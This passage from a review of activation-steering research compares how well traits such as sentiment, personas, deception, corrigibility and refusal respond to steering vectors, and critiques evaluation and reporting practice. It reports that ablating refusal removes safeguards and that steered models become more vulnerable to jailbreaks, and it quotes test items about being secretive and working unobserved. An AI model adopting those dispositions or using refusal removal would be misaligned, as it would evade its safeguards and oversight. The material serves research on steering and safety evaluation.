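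Clymer and colleagues failed to uncover and steer deception, although the surveyed papers report 17 successes and one failure for truthfulness, a closely related concept. Tanneru and colleagues also failed when they tried to make a model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reached its decisions. Each of these is a single attempt, so the failures may reflect the methods more than the traits.

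Some of the conflict may come from using one name for several traits. Huang gives the example of asking a model who holds an office today after giving it a passage that names the previous holder. The model can be faithful to the passage and give the old name, or it can give the correct name, which isn't in the passage. Steering could improve one of these kinds of truthfulness and worsen the other, and a paper could report success on either.

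Which method works best also depends on the concept. In one family of methods, which includes the difference of means, researchers compute a vector from the model's activations on contrasting inputs. In another, they adjust a vector until the model produces the desired outputs. Wehner and colleagues found two comparisons of these families that they consider unbiased, in which the first family worked better for sentiment and the second for concrete topics. Brumley and colleagues compared two ways of deriving vectors from worked examples and found that one was better at changing general behaviour and the other at tasks that turn an input into a specified output. A low success rate for some type of trait may therefore mean that researchers used an unsuitable method. Within the first family, the difference of means performed best in six of seven papers, so it is a reasonable default, although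 this is another vote count.

### What changes when the evaluation changes

Differences in evaluation can also produce conflicting results. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluations should use open-ended text, account for the model's confidence in its words, allow comparison between behaviours, and include an informative baseline. They retested several vectors from Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts per dataset, one that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. The researchers measured how steering changed the likelihood of each continuation, focusing on the cases where the unsteered model least favoured the behaviour.

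On the hardest quarter of the open-ended cases, the corrigibility vector lowered the score of opposing continuations by 0.04 on a rescaled log-likelihood measure, but it also lowered the score of matching ones by 0.01. The vector for myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, also made both kinds of continuation less likely. A different method, which steers selected attention components towards truthfulness, raised the score of matching continuations and lowered that of opposing ones, each by 0.08.

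Pres and colleagues also report that the sycophancy vector had almost no effect. But they tested it on truthful and made-up statements, so this result measures a side effect on truthfulness and should not count as a failure to steer sycophancy. Their results table gives no standard errors, so the smallest changes are hard to tell from noise. It is more informative that the corrigibility vector did not make the matching continuations more likely, because it had produced a large gain on two-option questions.

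Later evaluations have looked more closely at side effects. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reduced a model's refusal of harmless requests while largely preserving its refusal of harmful ones, but the steered models were much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested conversations of up to ten turns and found that adding the same vector to every token produced a lot of repetition. They point out that nearly all evaluations use only a single turn, and that a safety benchmark with 17 datasets does not measure whether the steered text is coherent.

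### What a paper must report

The table lists the minimum information a meta-analyst needs from a steering paper and how often papers report each item, where someone has measured this.

| Information | Why it matters | How often papers report it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without the intervention | The effect is the change from this level | Most existing metrics include it, according to Pres and colleagues |
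| Spread across inputs | It gives the standard error and can reveal inputs that moved the wrong way | Many papers give only averages, according to Wehner and colleagues; no count |
| Every strength tried, and how the researchers chose one | Reporting only the best strength exaggerates the effect | No count |
| Coherence and general capabilities | A trait score may rise while the text becomes useless | 35% report changes in capabilities (Wehner and colleagues); 5 of 12 works check coherence (Goyal and Daumé) |
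| Number of independent prompts | Repeated answers to one prompt add little information | No count |

Goyal and Daumé compared 12 prominent methods and benchmarks, not a random sample. Five of the works check coherence, three others check performance on standard tests, and four check neither.

A baseline shows how much the trait changed, but some tests need a second comparison to show why. For tests with fixed answers, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the steering vector with a baseline that adds to the logits of the desired labels. If this baseline works as well as the vector, the vector may only be pushing the model towards a label, without changing how it handles the question.

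Researchers can choose the steering strength after seeing the results, which can inflate the reported effect. Suppose none of ten strengths has any effect, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard error of 0.1. The best of the ten will still show an effect of about 0.15 on average. In practice the bias is smaller because researchers usually reuse the same questions at each strength, so the errors are correlated. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) avoids the bias by choosing the strength on half of the prompts and reporting the score on the other half, though with ten prompts per concept, each half has only five. A single reported strength may also be too high, since *Steer Like the LLM* finds that beyond a certain strength, the trait score falls along with coherence for some methods.

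The number of prompts is easy to confuse with the number of answers. A researcher who generates 50 answers to each of 20 prompts has 1,000 answers. If half of the variation in the effect lies between prompts, those 1,000 answers estimate the average effect only about as precisely as 39 independent answers would. A meta-analyst who treated all 1,000 as independent would calculate a standard error about five times too small.

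Luo and colleagues show that better reporting is possible. They chose their statistical tests before seeing the corresponding results and kept a record of every failed or abandoned run. They also checked their automatic judge against three human raters, and when the judge failed that check, they treated the results that depended on it as descriptive only.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published meta-analysis that tests moderators across steered traits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) has a similar aim and compares five categories of behaviour to look for predictors of steering success. But all its results come from one experiment, so a meta-analysis would treat it as a single study.

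## Experiments that steer many traits under one protocol

Steering many traits in the same model, with the same method and scoring, avoids most of the problems that make published results hard to compare. But each trait still needs its own questions, and a layer or strength that suits one trait may not suit another.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues steered 40 traits in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and measured steerability as the slope of the logit difference against steering strength. Most of the traits came from a collection of questions written by a language model, which covers political and religious views, personality, interests and attitudes that matter for AI safety. In a typical question, the model answers Yes or No to whether it would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". The researchers used 40% of each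 trait's questions to compute the steering vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and the rest to test it.

Steerability differed widely between traits and between questions about the same trait. For a trait that responded well, such as willingness to accept a new goal that is no more or less dangerous than the old one, the slopes for individual questions formed a single cluster. Traits that responded poorly, such as myopia, more often produced two clusters. In some cases one cluster had negative slopes, which explains how steering could move the answers to almost half of a trait's questions in the wrong direction.

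The answer format is part of the explanation. The researchers randomly assigned the trait answer to A or B, and to Yes or No, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter or a word. Even so, many traits were easier to steer when the trait answer had a particular label. Steering generally worked better when that answer was Yes, but whether A or B worked better varied by trait.

Such a bias can produce two clusters. Suppose a vector raises the logit of the trait answer by 0.5 and the logit of Yes by 2, whatever the question. The trait answer's logit minus the other answer's logit then rises by 2.5 when Yes is the trait answer and falls by 1.5 when No is. If the questions are split equally between the two cases, the average gain is 0.5, which could be mistaken for a weak but real effect even though half of the questions moved away from the trait answer.

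In the real data, answer position and the choice between Yes and No explain much of the variation in steering's effect between questions for some traits, but leave most of it unexplained for others. Tan and colleagues note that recalibrating the logits would not remove this bias, because it corrects a model's propensity to choose Yes, and the bias is in how much steering changes that propensity.

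When the researchers repeated the search over layers for the traits that performed worst, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer does not explain the weak results either. They suggest other possible causes, including poor training questions and traits that aren't linear or that the model represents as several separate behaviours.

The ranking of traits was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The researchers conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They are right to say "dataset" rather than "trait", because each trait had only one set of questions, so the similarity could come from the trait itself or from the wording of its questions.

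They also tested whether a vector computed under an ordinary system prompt still works when another instruction tells the model to show or suppress the trait. Traits that had responded well before generally still did, with rank correlations between the two conditions of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the new prompt had greatly changed the model's tendency to show the trait without steering. This relationship was weak, but it is still a concern for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

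### Dispositions and knowledge

Two-option questions can't cover traits such as talking like a pirate, which appear only in written answers. Bas and Novak steered 50 traits of both kinds in Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. For each trait, they wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit its opposite or neutral behaviour, combined each prompt with 20 questions, and steered with the difference of means at layer 15. Their study also appears under the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*, so a meta-analysis should count it only once. The table compares the results of steering with those of their persona prompts.

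| Category | Example | Average trait score with steering | With prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

The fifth category, style and format cues, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than prompting on capital letters. Results also varied within the other categories. Steering had a small average advantage on misalignment, but the differences between traits were large. The hallucination vector raised that trait's score by more than 60 points over prompting, while the psychopathy vector did worse than prompting on Llama.

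Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A disposition such as extraversion affects how the model says almost anything, and a constant push in one direction can strengthen it. Imitating Marie Curie also requires specific facts about her life and work. On this account, a steering vector can shift the style of an answer, but it cannot supply those facts unless the prompt has already brought them up.

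This explanation is plausible for public figures, which had by far the largest gap. It is less convincing for archetypes, since talking like a pirate takes little more than a familiar vocabulary and tone. The paper's own strength sweep is a more serious problem for the explanation. Across strengths from 1 to 20, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, at modest strengths, while personality and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner. Only public figures stayed at the bottom. The low average for archetypes in the final comparison may therefore reflect the strength used more than the amount of knowledge they require.

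The table also reports absolute scores rather than changes from the unsteered model. An assistant trained to be helpful may already seem agreeable and conscientious, so part of the 90.8 for personality may not come from steering. Similar trait scores also don't mean that the answers were equally useful, since steering greatly reduced coherence and relevance. Bas and Novak acknowledge that an automatic judge may reward exaggerated answers, which would favour steering on the traits that are easiest to exaggerate.

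### The range of strengths that works

Comparing traits fairly requires knowing how each one responds across a wide range of steering strengths. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called ASTEER for this purpose in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. It covers 150 concepts, 50 everyday prompts and three small models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers steered with the difference of means at 45 strengths and with a vector from a linear classifier at 18 strengths. All the combinations produce about 1.4 million steered answers.

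A language model judge classified each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. An under-steered answer is coherent but lacks the concept, a successful answer contains the concept and still responds sensibly to the prompt, and an over-steered answer no longer responds sensibly to the prompt. For the concept "response with emojis", an ordinary explanation of machine learning is under-steered, the same explanation with a few emojis is successful, and a long row of emojis is over-steered. The judge agreed closely with human annotators on a random sample of 600 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

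As steering strength increases, under-steering becomes steadily less common and over-steering more common, so the success rate rises and then falls in an inverted U. Bas and Novak found the same shape in their trait scores, which is more surprising because they scored coherence separately. Very strong steering apparently damages the text so badly that even the intended trait becomes hard to recognise.

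Because of the inverted U, the result of comparing traits at one fixed strength depends on where each trait's useful range lies. Fan and colleagues found that some concepts went from under-steering to over-steering within a small range of strengths, while others had a wide range in between. The useful range also varied with the prompt, though less than with the concept, and depended heavily on the model and method. In two of the models, vectors from the classifier needed strengths about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors did to have a similar effect.

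Success rates were between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and method. These rates are averages over all strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong. A concept that succeeded on every prompt at 9 of the 45 strengths and failed at the other 36 would have a success rate of only 20%, even though any of those 9 strengths would steer it perfectly. A low rate may mean that a concept has a narrow useful range, that it rarely succeeds at any strength, or both. Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens, so finding a good strength takes less computation.

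The researchers divided the concepts into three levels of abstraction. The low level contains surface features such as emojis, capital letters and bullet points. The middle level contains features of tone and argument, such as sarcasm or analogies, and the high level contains personas, topics and overall framing. Surface features had the lowest success rate for every combination of model and method, at 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for the other two levels. These rates exclude combinations of prompt and concept that already succeeded without steering.

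Steering succeeds much more often under a different definition of success. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered 67 behaviours in each of three models, also with the difference of means. They counted a behaviour as steerable if its average score moved significantly in the intended direction on at least one of six sets of prompts and never moved significantly the other way. By this test, 52 behaviours were steerable in each of the two Gemma 3 models and 47 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or 70% to 78%. These rates don't necessarily contradict the 11% to 23% in ASTEER, because a modest shift in an average can be highly significant even if few individual answers change enough to show the trait clearly.

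### Side effects on other traits

Steering one trait usually changes others. Ong and colleagues scored every steered answer on all 67 behaviours to measure how steering each one affected the rest. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. In a small control test, steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

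A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in these effects. Steering tends to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative, explanation and guidance, or more terse. In the strongest side effect in Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. Answer length explains at most 19% of the measured effects, so word count alone doesn't account for the pattern. The same behaviours vary together much less in unsteered text, where the main pattern explains only 9% to 10% of the variance.

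A vector for initiative and a vector for using examples may both succeed mainly because they make answers more elaborate. If so, their successes are not separate evidence about two traits. Ong and colleagues estimate that the side effects of steering have only about five effective dimensions, so the number of traits in a study may greatly overstate how much independent information it provides.

Steering towards one trait can strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakens the first. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

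When steering one behaviour changes another, the size of this side effect depends more on the behaviour affected than on the one steered. The affected behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour alone explains 5% to 15%. Some behaviours move easily whichever behaviour is steered, including some whose own vectors did not work. Of the 1,124 significant side effects in Gemma 3 4B, 172 fell on behaviours that had failed the steerability test. A failed vector is therefore poor evidence that a trait is hard to steer, because a vector made for another trait may move it.

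These results depend on an automatic judge. A second judge from another model family gave very similar rankings, but when one of the researchers rated 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, their agreement with the judge met the preset standard for only four. Broad patterns across thousands of pairs are probably more reliable than the effect for any one pair.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safety traits first released as SteeringControl, tests five methods for removing refusal and for reducing two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias. It then checks for changes in other areas, using 18 datasets and three main models. It measures effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% is 50% effective. It measures side effects as the root mean square of the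 changes in all the other areas.

Removing refusal was the most effective intervention, scoring more than 50% in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the two ablation methods. Reducing bias never scored above 20%, perhaps because the models already did well on the bias tests. Results for hallucination depended on the model. Steering to prevent unsupported claims barely worked in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen, but two methods improved accuracy by about half in Llama.

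The method mattered as much as the trait. For refusal, the ratio of effectiveness to side effects was between 4.6 and 9.7 with ablation, but below 1 with all three methods that add a vector. Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal, because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. The high effectiveness for refusal therefore applies to removing it, and is little evidence of how well anyone can increase it selectively.

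Side effects were largest for social behaviours, which include sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human qualities and trying to prolong the conversation. Performance on one of these behaviours fell by 76% in the worst case. Moral judgement and political views were also vulnerable. Removing refusal reduced agreement with common moral judgements by up to 26%, though in some models it had almost no effect. Steering to reduce hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Reasoning hardly changed, with average side effects below 2%.

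The ranking of vulnerable traits fits Ong and colleagues' finding that side effects depend mostly on which trait is affected. The direction of the side effects is less predictable, as the political results show. Siu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that unrelated traits may overlap inside a model because it has to represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

Experimenters can limit the side effects of steering. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, steering refusal or hallucination was more effective, but side effects often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. For refusal, this kept the higher effectiveness, while side effects stayed close to their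 level with the filter. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary prompts.

### Conflicting results for surface features

The results of these experiments conflict most clearly on surface features. These did worst in ASTEER, yet style cues were among the traits with the highest peaks in Bas and Novak's strength sweep. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the conflict. It tests traits from three domains (personality, sentiment and language features) at three levels of exactness. In one example, the model must be more redundant at the first level, restate each point in other words at the second, and use the characters "(i.e.," at the third. In the sentiment domain, one trait's three levels are high enthusiasm, celebratory emphasis and the word "hooray".

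They scored answers from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, then took the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. Steering Gemma 2 9B with the difference of means gave an average of 3.0 at the first level, 2.9 at the second and 0.1 at the third, which is about the same as without steering. Prompting scored around 3 at all three levels. The same drop in steering scores occurred in the other two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

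At the first two levels, steering scored about as well on language features as on personality and sentiment. It failed on all three when it had to produce one exact word or symbol, so the failures were not due to a trait concerning wording instead of character.

| Experiment | Surface features | Choice of strength | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | Double spacing, capitals, punctuation | Peak of a sweep | Trait score from 0 to 100 | Among the highest peaks, but mixed in the final comparison |
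| Fan and colleagues | 50 features, from emojis to exact numbers of sentences | Average over all strengths | Concept present in a coherent answer | Lowest of three levels |
| Xu and colleagues | 24 exact words or symbols | Best strength on separate questions | Concept, instruction and fluency combined | Close to zero with the difference of means |

The most important design difference between ASTEER's levels of abstraction is probably how exact their requirements are. The low level includes emojis and bold text, but also answers with exactly three bullet points, answers in exactly four sentences, and several fixed phrases. Fan and colleagues say that some of these seemed impossible and that they kept them on purpose. At the high level, a concept such as "response mentions music" needs only a passing reference. Comparing the levels therefore partly means comparing strict requirements with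 lenient ones.

Exact requirements might be hard to meet by steering because the experimenter adds the same vector at every token. This suits a feature that should continue throughout the answer, such as a formal tone. But to write exactly three bullet points, the model must produce a third and then stop, and the vector is just as strong after the third as before the first. This cannot be the whole explanation, since capital letters should also continue throughout an answer, and Bas and Novak often failed to produce them.

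Scoring could widen the gap. A judge using a 100-point scale can give partial credit to an answer with four bullet points instead of three, while a judge who must decide whether the concept is present should call it a failure. Averaging over strengths could also lower the scores of surface features if they work only in a narrow range of strengths, whereas reporting the peak score would hide this. But Xu and colleagues chose the best strength on separate questions and still found almost no success with exact markers, so a poor choice of strength can't explain all the failures.

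*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) explains that some researchers compute vectors from the activation at the last token of the prompt, while others average over the tokens of the answer. This choice may matter more for surface features than for tone. If three of the 150 tokens in an answer are emojis, only 2% of the activations in the average come from emojis, whereas almost every token can contribute to an average for formality. The activation at the end of the prompt might indicate more clearly whether the model will use emojis, but it might miss features that depend on what the model has already written.

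One result suggests that the way researchers find the vector does matter. Xu and colleagues also tested RePS, a method that trains the vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of taking a difference of means. At the most exact level, RePS scored an average of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.0 in each of the other models. These scores are well below prompting but far above the difference of means, which averaged close to zero in Gemma and at most 0.2 in the others. A single steering vector can therefore produce at least some exact features, even though the usual method doesn't find that vector.

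The traits with the most exact requirements are also the ones the model shows least without steering. Gemma's average unsteered concept score was about 1.0 out of 4 at the first two levels and 0.06 at the third, because a model almost never writes "hooray" unprompted. The failures at the third level could come from the exact requirement, the rarity of the words, or both. To separate these causes, an experimenter could compare exact phrases the model already uses often with equally exact phrases it rarely uses.

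## Measurements inside the model that forecast steering success

A measurement that predicts which traits will respond to steering would save researchers a lot of work, and it might also help explain why some traits respond and others don't. Most of the proposed measurements use activations that researchers already record to compute the steering vector, so they take very little extra work.

### Agreement among the training examples

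A steering vector is an average of many differences, which may point in similar directions or in very different ones. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this in Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 of the two-option datasets that Tan and colleagues had used. They compared the activation difference for each training question, Δ, with the steering vector v using cosine similarity:

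cos(Δ, v) = Δ·v / (length of Δ × length of v)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The average over all training questions is the dataset's directional agreement.

Suppose a dataset has only two questions, with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their mean, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, they are just as long, but the steering vector is (1, 0) and the cosine similarity is only 0.32, so the vector approximates both differences poorly.

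Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects, and fewer of their questions moved the wrong way. A longer thesis by Braun uses the same model and datasets, so the two works count as one study. The thesis reports significant rank correlations between agreement and both outcomes. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is already significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the relationship is strong.

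Another result in the thesis suggests that the link between steerability and how well the differences agree is fairly strong. Braun also recorded how consistent each vector's direction was when computed from small samples, which depends on that agreement. The rank correlation between this consistency and steerability is about 0.74. The datasets ranked 29th and 32nd for steerability were clear exceptions, with consistency scores of 0.87 and 0.90, about as high as those of the best-ranked datasets.

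Even in the most steerable datasets, the individual differences agreed only moderately in direction. They were typically about twice as long as the steering vector, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable datasets. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be the inverse of this ratio, or roughly 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least.

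Vector length may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. When differences disagree, they partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. In the example, one vector is three times as long as the other. Braun compared datasets at the same multiplier, not the same vector length, so datasets with high agreement were also steered more strongly. This could explain some of the larger effects, but it is less likely to explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way, since lengthening a vector should not usually reverse its effect. Rescaling all the vectors to one length would show how much of the correlation remains.

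Braun's comparison of prompts is further evidence that agreement is not enough for steering to work. Braun tested the standard pairs, which differ only in the appended answer, and six alternatives with added instructions, worked examples or both, some of them without the appended answer. When the prompts contained only an added instruction, vectors from small samples were almost perfectly consistent for all 36 datasets, with scores between 0.96 and 1.00, but they steered no better than the others. Every pair of prompts contained the same two contrasting instructions, so the differences may have agreed mainly because the added text was the same. All the tests used the plain question format, which may have disadvantaged vectors from other formats.

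Steering vectors trained on different kinds of prompt for the same trait had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Braun concludes that steerability depends on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts probably can't fix poor steerability. But the vectors differed much more in which individual questions they moved the wrong way, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. A question that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore respond well to another vector for the same trait.

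A trait can be linear even when agreement between the differences is low. Suppose every difference is the sum of a trait part, which is always the same, and a perpendicular label part, which points one way when the trait answer is Yes and the opposite way when it is No. If the label part is four times as long as the trait part, the cosine similarity is only 0.24, even though the trait is a single direction. Tan and colleagues found that answer labels do affect steering, and Braun treats this as one case of disagreement between differences. The distinction matters when explaining why a trait is hard to steer, because changing the question format might remove a label effect but would not make a nonlinear trait linear.

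### Separation along the steering vector

Braun and colleagues also measured how well the steering vector separates activations with the trait from activations without it. They projected both groups onto the vector and calculated the discriminability index:

d′ = (distance between the two groups' means) / (their typical standard deviation)

If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, about 2% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ is 4, and about 31% when d′ is 1. The two groups hardly overlapped in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones. Across the 36 datasets, those with a higher d′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

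Their explanation is that when the groups of activations are far apart, adding the same vector can move most of them from one group to the other. When the groups overlap, an activation's position along the vector is a poor indicator of whether the model is treating the answer as showing the trait, so shifting it along the vector may change little.

Agreement and separation are correlated, so they should not count as two independent explanations. Braun suggests that both may result from a coherent linear representation of the behaviour, but accepts that the study can't establish this. All the results come from one model answering two-option questions, and it is not yet known whether either measure predicts steering success in written answers.

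### A null result across 50 traits

Bas and Novak tested a predictor on written answers. For each of their 50 traits, they compared the "separation" between positive and negative examples with the average trait score that steering achieved. The correlation was −0.045 (p = 0.756), and the rank correlation was −0.122 (p = 0.397). They conclude that such measurements have negligible value for predicting success.

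With 50 traits, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.32 to 0.24. This rules out a strong relationship between the two quantities, but not a modest one in either direction.

It is unclear what Bas and Novak measured as separation, because they describe it in two ways. When they introduce the test, they describe it as the average difference in activations between positive and negative examples. When they list the analyses, they describe it as the difference in how strongly the two sets of examples express the trait, which a judge scores out of 100. The results fit the second description better. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, and the reported slope of −0.055 implies that the trait scores varied only about 1.2 times as much as the separation did. We would expect such similar variation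 if both were scores out of 100, but it would be a coincidence if separation were a distance between activations, which has unrelated units.

Unlike both versions, Braun's d′ divides the distance between groups by the spread within them. Groups can be far apart and still overlap heavily if the examples vary enough. Neither version measures whether the individual differences point the same way.

Bas and Novak also measured the outcome differently, using final trait scores rather than changes from the unsteered model. Suppose steering raises agreeableness from 80 to 90 and piracy from 5 to 65. Agreeableness has the higher final score, but piracy moved six times as far. The null result therefore doesn't refute Braun's predictors, though it counts against using the size of the contrast between examples as a shortcut for predicting steering success.

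Bas and Novak's experiment on the amount of training data suggests why a long steering vector may be a bad sign. As they added examples, the vector, which is an average of differences, became shorter, but steering improved and still worked at higher strengths. Sampling noise could produce this pattern. If the true difference has length 3 and each example adds random noise of length 20, the average of 10 examples has a typical length of about 7, most of it noise. With 100 examples, the typical length falls to about 3.6, most of it the true difference.

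### Whether the output layer can read the concept

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output step to an activation from an earlier layer. The output step normally turns the final activation into logits, so applying it earlier shows which token the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Billa gives the model prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and defines linear accessibility at a layer as the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the right token.

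To find information that the output layer can't yet read, Billa also trains a small neural network to adjust the activation before the output step. The two measurements lead to three predictions:

- If even the trained network can't recover the answer, the model has not yet represented the concept at that layer, and no steering method will work there.
- If the network succeeds but the logit lens fails, the information is present in a form that the output layer can't read. The difference of means will fail, though a more complex method might work.
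- If the logit lens succeeds, the difference of means should work.

Billa tested the third prediction most thoroughly, using 24 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers. A family's peak accessibility across layers strongly predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target word, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. The table gives some results for Gemma 2 2B.

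| Concept | Answers | Peak accessibility | Largest gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| Material | metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| Living thing | plant / animal | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| Parity | even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Sentiment | positive / negative | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| Danger | dangerous / safe | 0.00 | 0.001 |

In an earlier comparison of more varied families, the correlation was only 0.18 (p = 0.54). That p-value implies about 14 families, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.65. The interval is wide, but even its upper limit is well below the correlations for the controlled families.

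The varied families differed in ways that had little to do with how the model represents a concept. Arithmetic has many possible answers, and accessibility is averaged over all of them, but Billa steered towards only the digit 9. The vector for 9 used 74 prompts with that answer, while the vector for the word "dark" in the analogy family used only three and must have been very noisy. In the controlled families, every concept has two possible answers, with about 88 prompts for each and similar templates. Accessibility and steering success are therefore measured on the same words, and the vectors are about equally precise. Comparisons between traits need the same care, because a difference in the number or quality of examples can hide a real moderator or imitate one.

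Part of the high correlation comes from concepts that the output layer can't read at all and that barely respond to steering. Among families with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. Each correlation is based on only 9 to 14 families.

This predictor's success is not very surprising, because the output step is roughly linear. Adding a vector to an activation therefore changes the logits by about what the output step gives for the vector alone. If that includes a high logit for "Asia", steering will make "Asia" more likely. By contrast, steering did almost nothing for parity. Accessibility was moderate, but when Billa applied the output step to the steering vector, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd".

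Traits such as sycophancy have no single token that the vector could favour. A sycophantic answer may begin with "You're right", but it may also leave out an objection, which no particular word signals. Even the sentiment family tests only whether the model produces the word "positive" or "negative" as a label, so its poor result doesn't conflict with the many successful attempts to make a model write more positively.

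Steering also works at different layers for these families than for traits. In Gemma 2 2B, accessibility was zero throughout the first 16 of 26 layers for all five of the varied families that Billa describes in detail, and steering them at the middle layer had little or no effect. But researchers commonly steer traits successfully at middle layers, including layer 13 of 32 in Braun's experiments. The middle layer also worked when Billa removed refusal from a small Llama model, though the predictor in that test was the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, not accessibility. Separation correlated with the steering effect at 0.945 across eight layers for that one trait, so it helps with choosing a layer but doesn't show which traits will respond.

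### Forecasting from the first few tokens

The measurements described so far come before any steering. Fan and colleagues let the steered model write a few tokens, then forecast how the complete answer will turn out. They developed their classifier, SteerBoost, on the steered answers in ASTEER, which a judge labelled as under-steered, successful or over-steered.

SteerBoost works in three steps:

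1. The steered model generates the first six tokens of an answer.
2. The same model processes exactly the same tokens without steering. Since the text is identical, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the added vector.
3. A large set of small decision trees uses these differences, measured at four token positions and seven layers, to predict the outcome. It also receives the steering strength and the length of the vector.

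The researchers trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and held back 30. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each outcome and averages the results across the three outcomes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores at most about 0.33. For difference-of-means steering, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on new prompts with concepts from training and between 0.69 and 0.72 on unseen concepts. Steering with vectors from a linear classifier was harder to forecast, with scores between 0.65 and 0.69 on unseen concepts.

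The classifier was best at detecting over-steered answers, identifying about 90% of them. It was least accurate on successful answers, misclassifying between 20% and 37% of them as under-steered. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens. The direction of the change in the activations was more informative than its size, especially whether the change still pointed along the steering vector at later layers.

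Fan and colleagues used the forecast to shorten the search for a working steering strength. They ranked the 45 strengths by predicted chance of success and tried up to 20 of them. This found a working strength almost as often as trying all 45 did, and generated about 11% as many tokens.

A measurement can predict whether a steering attempt will succeed without explaining why a trait is hard to steer. Suppose steering works for one concept at every strength from 2 to 10, but for another only from 4 to 5. A classifier could use the activations to label every attempt correctly, because weak steering barely changes them and overly strong steering noticeably disrupts them. Its predictions would show how wide each range is but would not explain why the second is so narrow.

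Much of the variation in ASTEER comes from differences in steering strength. A classifier given only the strength and the vector's length scored between 0.50 and 0.64 on unseen concepts, and using the full set of measurements raised the score by 0.08 to 0.17. To test whether the measurements predict differences between traits, a researcher would forecast a success rate for each of the 30 unseen concepts and compare it with the actual rate. That test would have a sample size of 30, regardless of how many answers the dataset contains.

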